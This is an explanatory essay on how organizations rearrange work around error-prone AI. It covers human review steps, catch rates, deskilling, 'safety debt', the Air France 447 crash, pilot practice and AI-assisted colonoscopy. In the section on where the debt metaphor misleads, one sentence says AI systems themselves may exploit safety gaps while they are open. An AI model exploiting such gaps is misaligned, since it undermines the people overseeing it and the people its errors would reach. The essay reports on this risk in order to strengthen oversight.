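# Redesigning work around unreliable AI, and the safety debt it can create

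## Unreliable AI, redesigned work and the idea of safety debt

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft documents, read medical scans, write software and drive cars, and they make errors in all of these tasks. Organizations that want to use them anyway rearrange the work so that a person or another system finds the errors before they do harm. Airlines did this when they introduced the autopilot, and hospitals, software companies and robotaxi operators are doing it now. Such redesigns are often sensible, and some work well, but they raise two concerns. People who check a machine's work instead of doing it themselves may lose the skill that checking requires, or never gain it. An organization may also come to depend on an arrangement that fails badly when conditions change, or that nobody can easily undo. Since 2018 a small literature has used the term "safety debt" for safety work that an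 organization puts off, by analogy with financial debt.

A thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows the parts of such a redesign. An analyst has to write a one-page brief using figures from three companies' filings, which takes ninety minutes without help. An AI model now writes the draft, and the analyst checks it against the filings. This change in who does what, in what order and with which checks is a workflow redesign. The model is the AI component, the part of a work process that an AI system performs with a known error rate. The analyst's check is the review step, in which a person or another system checks the AI component's output before it takes effect.

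In Lijo's example, one analyst reads the draft carefully, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. A colleague reads the same draft, accepts it and finishes in six minutes. A review step's catch rate is the share of errors it finds, so the first analyst's catch rate on this brief is 100% and the second's is zero. Both also need a fallback, a way to complete the brief when the model is unavailable or they can't trust it. For now, they still know how to do the work themselves, which takes ninety minutes.

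Measuring only speed favours the analyst who takes six minutes. This is partly why Wu, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *When Does AI Augment Work?*, want organizations to measure whole workflows as well as usage, headcount and output per hour, which can miss the hours people spend on checking and repair. They would record what the AI may generate, decide or execute, where people review or override it, and what happens with unfamiliar cases and failures. In their account, how much an organization can safely delegate depends on whether a qualified person can see a failure by inspecting the output, whether there is time to correct it before serious harm, and how bad a wrong decision would be.

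### Ways of arranging the checks

The simplest arrangement, and a common one, is for a person to review everything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, of which 74% rely mainly on human evaluation and 68% run at most ten steps before somebody intervenes. But the time spent checking limits how much time the AI can save. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI uses to test models, Lijo calculates that review time alone limits the speed-up from the 2025 model GPT-5 to 3.6 times, however good its drafts are.

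To save people's attention, designers can have the AI decide the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. How much this saves depends on more than the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other.

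In jobs where two people already check the work, an AI can replace one of them. The value of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. If each checker misses 20% of errors and the misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors get past both, but the figure stays at 20% if both miss the same ones. An AI may well miss different errors from a person, which would help, but the person may also rely on the AI's verdict.

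Alternatively, people check only a sample. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much passing such a check raises the probability that a document is sound. In its example, half of all documents are sound, the other half contain two false claims each, and a reviewer checks five random claims in every document. With ten claims per document, a faulty document passes 22% of the time, and a document that passes has an 82% chance of being sound. With eighty claims, a faulty document passes 88% of the time, and a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50% to only 53%. To get back to 80%, the reviewer would have to check forty of the eighty claims. Sampling is therefore least informative when the output is long and mostly right, as it is from a good AI component. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a claim, so real samples are probably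 less informative still.

Finally, another AI can do the checking. Lijo tested this with AI-written briefs based on company filings. An AI reviewer that was given the drafter's correct error rate let no wrong figure through. When he told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong one. The checker also may not be independent. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt* that agreement among several AI agents is not independent evidence when the agents rely on the same sources, methods or earlier outputs. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards they had counted as independent, and two copies of a model with the same blind spot could easily fail this way.

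### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of these arrangements leave a person in the process. The classic account of how this affects the person is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, this means checking that the automatic system is working properly and taking over when it is not.

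Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long period watching the machine "may now be an inexperienced one". Operators also usually take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

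People also retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The problem also arises in the short term. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in after an alarm has to act without that preparation.

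Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant's owners installed the computer because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, an operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

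She therefore argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in human training, and called this perhaps the final irony. She found limits to most of the remedies she considered. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Artificial failures would keep operators alert but also teach them to distrust the system. Automatic shutdown works well where stopping has no serious consequences, but not for an aircraft in the air. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

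Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, not an experiment of her own, and her paper does not show that automation makes work less safe overall. She reported a simulator study in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. Her narrower claim is that trouble will come in rare failures, after long quiet periods, and among people who have had no practice. It is uncertain how far this applies to someone who reviews AI drafts all day, since that person is reading and judging, not watching a steady dial. Wu and colleagues think that reviewers stay competent only if their employers deliberately give them enough substantive review work and exposure to AI failures.

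Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have names for the separate mechanisms. The vigilance decrement is the decline in attention when someone watches for rare events over a long time. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Failure to acquire skill occurs when a novice never gains a skill because the AI component does the work that would have taught it. Wu and colleagues consider this a particular danger because organizations first hand AI the routine tasks with easily checked results, and junior workers learn to judge by doing those same tasks. A deskilled worker can presumably recover a skill with practice, but a novice who never had it would need to be taught, and after enough years there may be no one left to teach it.

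Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It overlaps with inattention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a much-cited review summarized in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), found that people give less attention to the channels that a machine handles. But automation bias can also affect someone who is attending to the problem. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 questions for which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them much more accurate where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they gained almost nothing and adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This is a problem for any workflow in which the AI passes its uncertain cases to a person, because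 those cases depend on the person's own judgement.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how these mechanisms can combine without anyone noticing. An AI component processes 1,000 items and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors finds 40 of the 50 and lets 10 through. The developer then cuts the AI's error rate to 1%. Because the reviewer now sees errors so rarely, their attention slackens and their catch rate falls to 20%, so 8 of the 10 errors per 1,000 items get through. That is fewer than before, so the system looks fine by the measure customers care about. Then conditions change, perhaps because a new kind of item comes in, and the AI's error rate returns to 5%. The reviewer still catches only 20%, so 40 of the 50 errors get through.

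| Period | AI error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Catch rate | Errors found | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| After the AI improves | 1% | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
| After conditions change | 5% | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |

The final AI is no worse than the original, yet four times as many errors get past the reviewer. A manager who counts the errors the reviewer finds could easily take the final figure for good news, since it is 10 per thousand, up from 2 but far below the original 40.

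Lijo's mathematical model of checking suggests that errors can escape review even when the reviewer isn't slacking. In the model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An error takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it and causes c minutes of trouble later if it escapes. To minimize total time, the reviewer should check for κ ln(q/q†) minutes, where q is the AI's error rate and q† = κ/(c − R) is the threshold below which checking takes more time than it saves. As long as the AI's error rate stays above that threshold, errors escape at the same rate, q†, so a better AI makes the work faster without improving its quality.

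Lijo's illustrative values are 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 if it escapes, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. With those values, an AI that errs at 5% calls for almost nine minutes of checking per item and a catch rate of 83%. When the AI improves to 1%, the best policy is less than one minute and a catch rate of 15%. Between 8 and 9 errors per thousand escape in both periods. If the AI then slips back to 5% and the reviewer keeps the one-minute habit, 42 escape. These are very nearly the invented numbers above, and they come from a reviewer who did the sensible thing and saved about 134 hours per thousand items. The damage comes from a belief about the AI that has gone out of date. (Real reviewers may of course behave differently; Lijo has tested the model only on AI reviewers, which tended to check either everything or nothing.)

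This calculation assumes that reviewers keep their skill. A reviewer in the model who learns that the AI has got worse goes back to checking for nine minutes per item and catches 83% of errors again. But suppose lack of practice has doubled the time it takes to find an error, from five minutes to ten. Then even a reviewer who knows the true error rate, and now checks each item for nearly eleven minutes, lets through 17 errors per thousand items, twice as many as before. An organization that has measured the new error rate can correct misplaced trust by telling its reviewers what it is, but lost skill takes longer to restore.

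### From technical debt to safety debt

In the worked example, the organization saved time in the middle period but bore the consequences later. Programmers have long called this debt. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on a program for managing cash investments, Cunningham (1992) wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt". A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon go back and rewrite the code. If they do not, every minute they spend on the imperfect code counts as interest. In *Technical Debt*, Fowler (2019) gives the example of a new feature that would take four days in a well-organized program but takes six in a confusing one. The two extra days are the interest.

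*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015), extended the idea to programs that learn from data. Such programs have the usual maintenance problems and some that arise only at the level of the whole system, where hidden debt "compounds silently". Other teams may feed a model's output into their own systems without telling its owners, who then break those systems when they change the model, even if the change is an improvement. Or a team may build a second model to correct the first and a third to correct the second, until improving any one of them makes the whole system perform worse. Sculley and colleagues also observed that a combination of models often works because the models make unrelated errors, and that improving one model can make the combination less accurate if its remaining errors are more like those of the other models.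 An AI and its human reviewer are also a combination, so the same thing could happen to them. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, by Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), reviewed 60 studies and counted 31 types of AI technical debt, which it linked to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities.

The term safety debt came from a project on rescue drones. In 2018 Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser, in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, described software meant to fly up to 50 drones at once. The drones had to stay at least three metres apart at all times. The team got simultaneous flight working long before it had collision avoidance it trusted. To continue field tests, it added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap. This made the tests acceptable but left the original requirement unmet. Cleland-Huang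 and Vierhauser defined safety debt as "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that allow an early release. In another incident in the same project, an operator new to the role took manual control as the human fallback with the throttle lever fully down, and the drone fell thirty metres and broke. The short-term remedy was to train operators to check the lever until the engineers could find a way to make the drone hover at handover.

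Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, widened the definition to the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach an AI system has and the one it needs. The drone team knew about its debt because it had decided to take it on. Under the wider definition, a gap can also open without any decision, when the AI's abilities or the conditions of its use change but the safeguards don't. For a workflow, it is useful to compare the safeguards it has with those its safety claims require. Wallich and Douglas want developers to record such gaps in a register.

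Three terms from finance help to describe a safety debt. The principal is the initial cost of closing the gap, the interest is how much that cost grows over time, and the exposure is the risk of harm while the gap stays open. In the worked example, the organization claims that its reviewer catches 80% of errors when the true figure is 20%. The principal is the cost of restoring the reviewer's time, attention and practice. Interest accrues as people who learned the job by hand retire and are replaced by newcomers who never did it. The exposure is about 30 additional escaped errors per thousand items, multiplied by the chance that the AI's error rate returns to 5%. Interest and exposure can change independently. If the organization starts to use the same workflow for more important decisions, the gap may cost no more to close next year but be far more dangerous.

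Verification debt is a narrower idea, which Celik and Al-Hashimi define as the checking that somebody still has to do before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. An unchecked AI suggestion creates this debt only when a researcher builds on it, for instance by designing an experiment around it. The debt grows with each further step, because an error would then spoil more work and the original basis becomes harder to reconstruct. Their example is OpenAI's release in October 2026 of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, some of which later needed revision or withdrawal. A mathematician who uses a lemma from an unverified manuscript takes on its verification debt. Software engineers also use the phrase, and the trade publication LeadDev quotes the complaint that people must now check more code by hand than they realistically can. Verification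 debt can exist even when reviewers are as skilled as ever, because there is too much for them to read.

### Where the metaphor misleads

Unlike a borrower who signs for a loan, an organization can take on safety debt without agreeing to it or knowing its size. In the worked example, the organization's catch rate fell without a decision, and no document will show the fall unless somebody tests the reviewer with known errors. Even an organization that knows about its gap may be unable to estimate what closing it would take because, as Wallich and Douglas note, closing some gaps in AI safety means solving open scientific problems. They add that adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may exploit a gap while it is open, a risk that ordinary loans don't carry.

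Financial debt also falls mostly on the person who took it on and on a lender who agreed to the risk. Allman (2012) observed in *Managing Technical Debt* that in software, the person who takes a shortcut can usually leave others to deal with the consequences, such as maintenance programmers, help-desk staff and customers, and that this encourages shortcuts. With safety debt, the others may be patients or pedestrians who had no say and may be hurt, a harm that the word "interest" understates.

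Some debt is rational, though the word can sound like an accusation. Allman says technical debt almost never needs to be repaid in full, and is not worth repaying when the interest is less than the cost of the repair. Celik and Al-Hashimi argue similarly that research would stop if scientists had to verify every proposition. They would check only what the next important decision depends on and have a named person accept the rest. In Lijo's model, a reviewer should not check at all if the AI's error rate is low enough, but showing with 95% confidence that an AI is below his 0.85% threshold takes 352 checked drafts without a single error. Rational debt can still end badly, and Allman gives an example from the University of California, Berkeley. Its technology chief declined to spend a million dollars upgrading an email system that the university planned to replace within twelve months. In November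 2011, two disks failed in quick succession during unusually heavy use, and the system went down.

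## Airline pilots and the autopilot

Airlines reorganized skilled work around a machine decades before language models existed, and the effects on pilots are well documented. Like people who review an AI's work, pilots supervise a system that nearly always performs well and have to take over when it doesn't. Unlike modern AI, an autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, and it errs far less often than most AI components do.

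### What the automation took over

Several systems share the work in a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the controls to hold a course and altitude, and the autothrottle sets engine power. The flight director works out which way to steer and shows this as crossbars on the main display, which a pilot can follow by hand. A flight management computer holds the whole route and takes the aircraft from one waypoint to the next. Together they can control an airliner from just after take-off until it lands. Senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, estimate that airline pilots use automation 90% of the time, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use* (2016). No industry-wide data confirm the figure.

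One pilot, called the pilot flying, is responsible for controlling the aircraft's path, either by hand or through the automation. The other monitors the path, the instruments and the first pilot's actions. The crew can switch the autopilot off, and it disconnects automatically and sounds an alarm when its sensors give conflicting readings. The pilot flying must then steady the aircraft by hand while the other pilot watches. They should work out what has failed and find the right procedure only after the aircraft is steady.

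Airspace has changed too. Aircraft above 29,000 feet once had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically. Regulators halved that distance, and airlines must use the autopilot to maintain it. By 2016 the FAA had also introduced more than 1,550 flight procedures that rely on automation. These changes save fuel and make room for more aircraft, but they are hard to reverse and leave pilots with practically no chance to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

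### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which waited 23 months for search teams to recover the flight recorders from the Atlantic seabed. About three and a half hours into the flight, the captain left the cockpit for a planned rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying was the less experienced, with 2,936 flying hours against his colleague's 6,547. He had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 18 take-offs and 16 landings, the phases in which airline pilots do most of their hand flying.

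At 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. One speed display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The flight control computers switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented the aircraft from stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) and loses much of its lift. The engines still worked and the aircraft was flyable. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust setting until the readings could be trusted again.

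Instead, the pilot flying moved his sidestick almost from stop to stop to correct a roll, and also pulled the nose up. Within seconds the aircraft was climbing steeply, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, and losing speed. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, read out some of the warning messages, then noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb.

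Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. It went on for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. About a minute after the disconnection, all three speed displays were working and agreed, but by then the aircraft was stalling. When the captain returned half a minute later, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

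### Practice, displays, training and teamwork

BEA attributes part of this to a lack of manual practice. Neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where the air is thin and the margin before a stall is small. BEA's investigators thought this lack of training amplified the excessive first movements of the stick, which they attributed mainly to surprise. They found it much harder to explain why the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and could only suggest possible reasons, such as an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. The copilots had apparently never learned to fly by hand at high altitude, so this was more a failure to acquire skill than a case of deskilling. An internal Air France review had also found the handling skills of some long-haul pilots to be poor, which is some evidence of a wider problem.

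The displays made the problem hard to recognize. The computers had detected that the speed readings were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. Instead, the pilots saw a quick succession of messages about the consequences, while an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director's crossbars vanished and then came back, at times indicating that the nose should go up. No instrument showed the angle of attack. The computers also discarded the angle-of-attack reading whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot flying correctly pushed the nose down, the reading became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling up.

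Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the exercise did not include the burst of messages they saw over the Atlantic. In training, they had encountered stall warnings only at low altitude and when they expected them. Their theory courses had taught them that a shaking aircraft might be flying too fast. On the A330 such shaking occurs only near a stall, and BEA thinks the pilot flying may have believed he was going too fast.

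Teamwork also failed. The captain had not said clearly who was in charge in his absence and had left no instructions for the storm zone ahead. The copilots did not tell each other what they were trying to do, and neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. At one point the monitoring pilot took control, and the other took it back almost immediately, without saying anything. Air France had not systematically prepared copilots to run a cockpit without the captain.

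The BEA does not rank these causes, and the accident is not simple proof that autopilots make pilots forget how to fly. More hand flying at altitude might have made the first control inputs gentler, but it would not have provided the missing message or kept the stall warning on.

The accident also exposed a gap in the safety case. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that Pitot probes could ice up, and Air France had started to replace them, modifying the first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before the flight departed. They considered the risk acceptable because crews had an emergency procedure for it. But when BEA studied earlier losses of airspeed in cruise, it found that crews generally had not used the procedure. Those flights had not strayed far from their paths, so nobody had treated this as a danger. This was a safety debt, because the safety case relied on a review step that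 did not work as claimed. BEA also pointed out that the industry expected crews to control the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. A crew that loses its grasp of the situation may fail at both, so the two steps share a common cause of failure.

### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had an average of 17,844 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different systems and counted the errors large enough to matter in service, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A second pilot did what he was asked but offered no advice.

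The pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand. Only 2 of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all off. Yet when they flew an approach without the autopilot or flight director, none of the 16 missed an assigned altitude, and they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in only 3 of 48 cases. They struggled more when they had to abandon the landing and climb away, a busy manoeuvre in which they made speed errors in up to 38% of cases.

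The pilots did worse at the mental part of flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. Almost all of them could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But 7 of the 16 misjudged when to abandon the approach, 6 then failed to fly the published heading, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. The pilots remembered how the equipment worked but often lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that pilots in this situation have to build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

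The researchers then disabled the automatic fault alerts and made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave false readings, every pilot noticed something wrong, but 12 of the 16 ignored the flight director and trusted the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. In the test closest to Air France 447, a blockage made all the airspeed readings wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half set it off four or more times. Unlike the Air France crew, 14 correctly lowered the nose at the first warning. All but one eventually worked out what was wrong.

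These results agree with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which pilots who had not flown for four months kept most of their physical skill but lost much of their procedural skill. Casner and colleagues suggest a possible reason why pilots who fly every week might show the same pattern. They asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed indication failed (0.76). Watching the automation closely may therefore preserve mental skills, although with 16 volunteers it is equally possible that some people are more attentive at everything.

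The study also cannot show how much skill any of these pilots lost, because nobody tested them before they moved to automated aircraft. It probably understates the problem for younger pilots. All 16 had learned to fly on basic instruments, and Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring result about physical control might not hold for pilots who get less of that training.

It is less clear how much practice pilots need. In a 2010 study by Gillen for the Flight Safety Foundation, which the Office of Inspector General summarizes, 30 experienced US airline pilots flew a set of manoeuvres using only basic instruments. Four in five said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs, on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Either their practice was the wrong kind, perhaps because they normally had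 the flight director to follow, or they practised less than they said. Casner and colleagues also found little sign that the practice pilots reported made a difference. Pilots whose airlines at least sometimes trained them to deal with puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest.

### Getting pilots to practise

After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that European regulators require regular hand-flown exercises in stall recovery, including at high altitude. In 2013, the FAA adopted a rule that required US airlines to add several hand-flown exercises by 2019, including recovery from full stalls and dangerous attitudes, flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and arrivals and departures. That year, the FAA also issued an alert that encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often.

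The FAA's most detailed guidance is *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is advisory. It recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand, at least periodically for an entire departure or arrival and potentially for a whole flight. The captain should decide when this is sensible, considering weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also cautions that familiar exercises may not reveal a pilot's real skill, and suggests surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. In support of this, a 2013 NASA study found that pilots' trained responses to predictable emergencies might not carry over to unexpected ones.

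The effect of all this on safety is largely unknown. The Office of Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA had not checked whether its alert had increased hand flying. Of nine airlines the auditors visited, only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of those two allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in them. Recurrent checks were also a weak test of manual skill. A pilot authorized to conduct them told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake. Training has presumably improved since the new exercises became compulsory after the audit, but in 2022 the FAA still described the loss of manual skill as a potential vulnerability.

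The auditors did not estimate the cost of the additional training. Simulator sessions take up instructors' and pilots' time, and hand flying on regular flights adds to the crew's workload and makes the flight less precise. Hand flying probably also carries a small risk, which is why the FAA wants captains to choose quiet moments for it. But practicing at quiet moments in good weather prepares pilots poorly for taking over at night in a storm.

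### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft makers and airlines have also looked at whether better automation would allow smaller crews. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and opposes the idea, describes two versions. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls for long stretches of the cruise while the other rested, probably outside the cockpit. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of both from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre.

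The study, published in June 2025, concluded that it was not currently possible to show that even the first version would be as safe as normal operations, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers found today's cockpits could not adequately make up for a pilot who became incapacitated or drowsy, or for the loss of cross-checking between two people. These conclusions reflect a lack of proof and the limits of present technology, so they do not rule out smaller crews permanently.

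EASA then paused its work on new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic safety backups, AVweb reported in *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. Airbus was expected to continue its research. Transport unions are campaigning to keep at least two pilots in the cockpit throughout every flight, and the ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls smaller crews cost-cutting sold as innovation. The unions have jobs to protect, but the EASA study supports their main safety argument.

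Regulators have also been reconsidering single-pilot flying in small jets, where it is already common. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with their conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the head of the agency supported looking for another way to let one pilot fly these jets (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

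Air France 447 doesn't clearly support either side. Two pilots were in the cockpit and still lost control. But the monitoring pilot noticed the climb and called for a descent, and BEA judged that his instructions would have been sufficient in the short term if his colleague had followed them fully. If one of the two had been resting, nobody would have been there to tell the other to descend. Accident statistics don't settle the matter either. US investigators found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents they reviewed from 1978 to 1990, but that sample leaves out the flights on which a second pilot caught the mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

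### Why flying got safer anyway

Flying became much safer during the same decades that automation spread, which is the obvious objection to these concerns. The Office of Inspector General criticizes the FAA in its audit, but begins by crediting automation with a significant contribution to safety. If pilots have lost some skill, the loss has evidently not outweighed the gains.

The objection is valid but limited. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automation cuts the number of dangerous situations by 90%, while lack of practice doubles the chance that a crew mishandles one. Accidents would still fall by 80%, so an airline that gave up its autopilots to preserve its pilots' skills would be making a bad trade. But accidents would fall by 90% if pilots also kept their skills, so the safety record does not show that practice is pointless. It also does not show how much of the improvement came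 from automation, since engines, training and air traffic control improved as well.

How far this reassurance extends to newer AI depends on what made automation safe in aviation. Manufacturers must certify an autopilot for a narrow task before airlines may use it. An autopilot usually sounds an alarm when it disconnects, whereas an AI that puts a wrong figure in a report gives no warning. Airlines employ licensed pilots whom examiners test regularly, and independent investigators study serious accidents in detail. After the Air France 447 crash, BEA made 41 safety recommendations. Few offices that use AI have comparable safeguards. Even in aviation, regulators do not assume that existing rules are adequate for AI, and EASA is working towards specific requirements for it, as Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

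In some ways, though, pilots have the harder job. The Air France crew had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely, while someone reviewing an AI's draft can usually stop and look something up. People who review the work of an error-prone AI component also get regular practice at finding errors, which pilots using a reliable autopilot do not. The pilots' problem of having to take over suddenly when out of practice should therefore become more relevant to other work as AI components improve and organizations give people less time to step in. With today's more error-prone systems, errors that reach people without any alarm may be the greater worry.

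## Colonoscopy: do doctors find less after AI has helped them?

The AI that hospitals use in colonoscopy leaves the doctor doing the whole job, unlike an autopilot, which takes over the flying. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. The endoscopist is looking for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can develop into cancer over several years. Removing an adenoma during the examination prevents it from becoming cancer.

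Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, and some systems also make a sound. The doctor decides whether the box contains a polyp or something harmless, such as a reflection of light, and whether to remove the polyp. Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues (2025) call the software a "second observer" in *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to expose every fold of the bowel.

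This means the doctor has to review the software's marks and also search for polyps independently. A box around normal tissue usually takes only a moment to check, but it sometimes leads to an unnecessary procedure. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) reports that doctors using the software remove roughly 11–39% more harmless polyps. Missing a polyp is the more dangerous error, because no box appears and the patient depends on the doctor noticing the polyp unaided.

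### Why the detection rate matters

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors find, because nobody knows how many there were. To estimate the total, researchers have to examine the same patient twice in succession. Spadaccini and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of more than 15,000 such examinations, in which doctors missed 26% of adenomas.

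Among 136 specialists who performed 314,872 colonoscopies, detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients of doctors in the top fifth were 48% less likely to develop cancer before their next scheduled examination than patients of doctors in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point of detection was associated with about a 3% lower risk. If the same relationship held when a doctor's rate fell by six points, that doctor's patients would face about a 20% higher risk. This estimate is rough because doctors with high detection rates may also protect their patients in other ways, such as by removing polyps more completely.

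Doctors in randomized trials find more adenomas when they use AI. Across 44 trials, the average detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Results in everyday practice have been less consistent, but a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals found a rise of four percentage points where the software was available, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Many of the additional adenomas are tiny and unlikely ever to become dangerous. No randomized trial has yet shown that the software reduces cancer or deaths. In May 2026, HMP Global Learning Network reported a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it, but other things may also have improved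 over that time.

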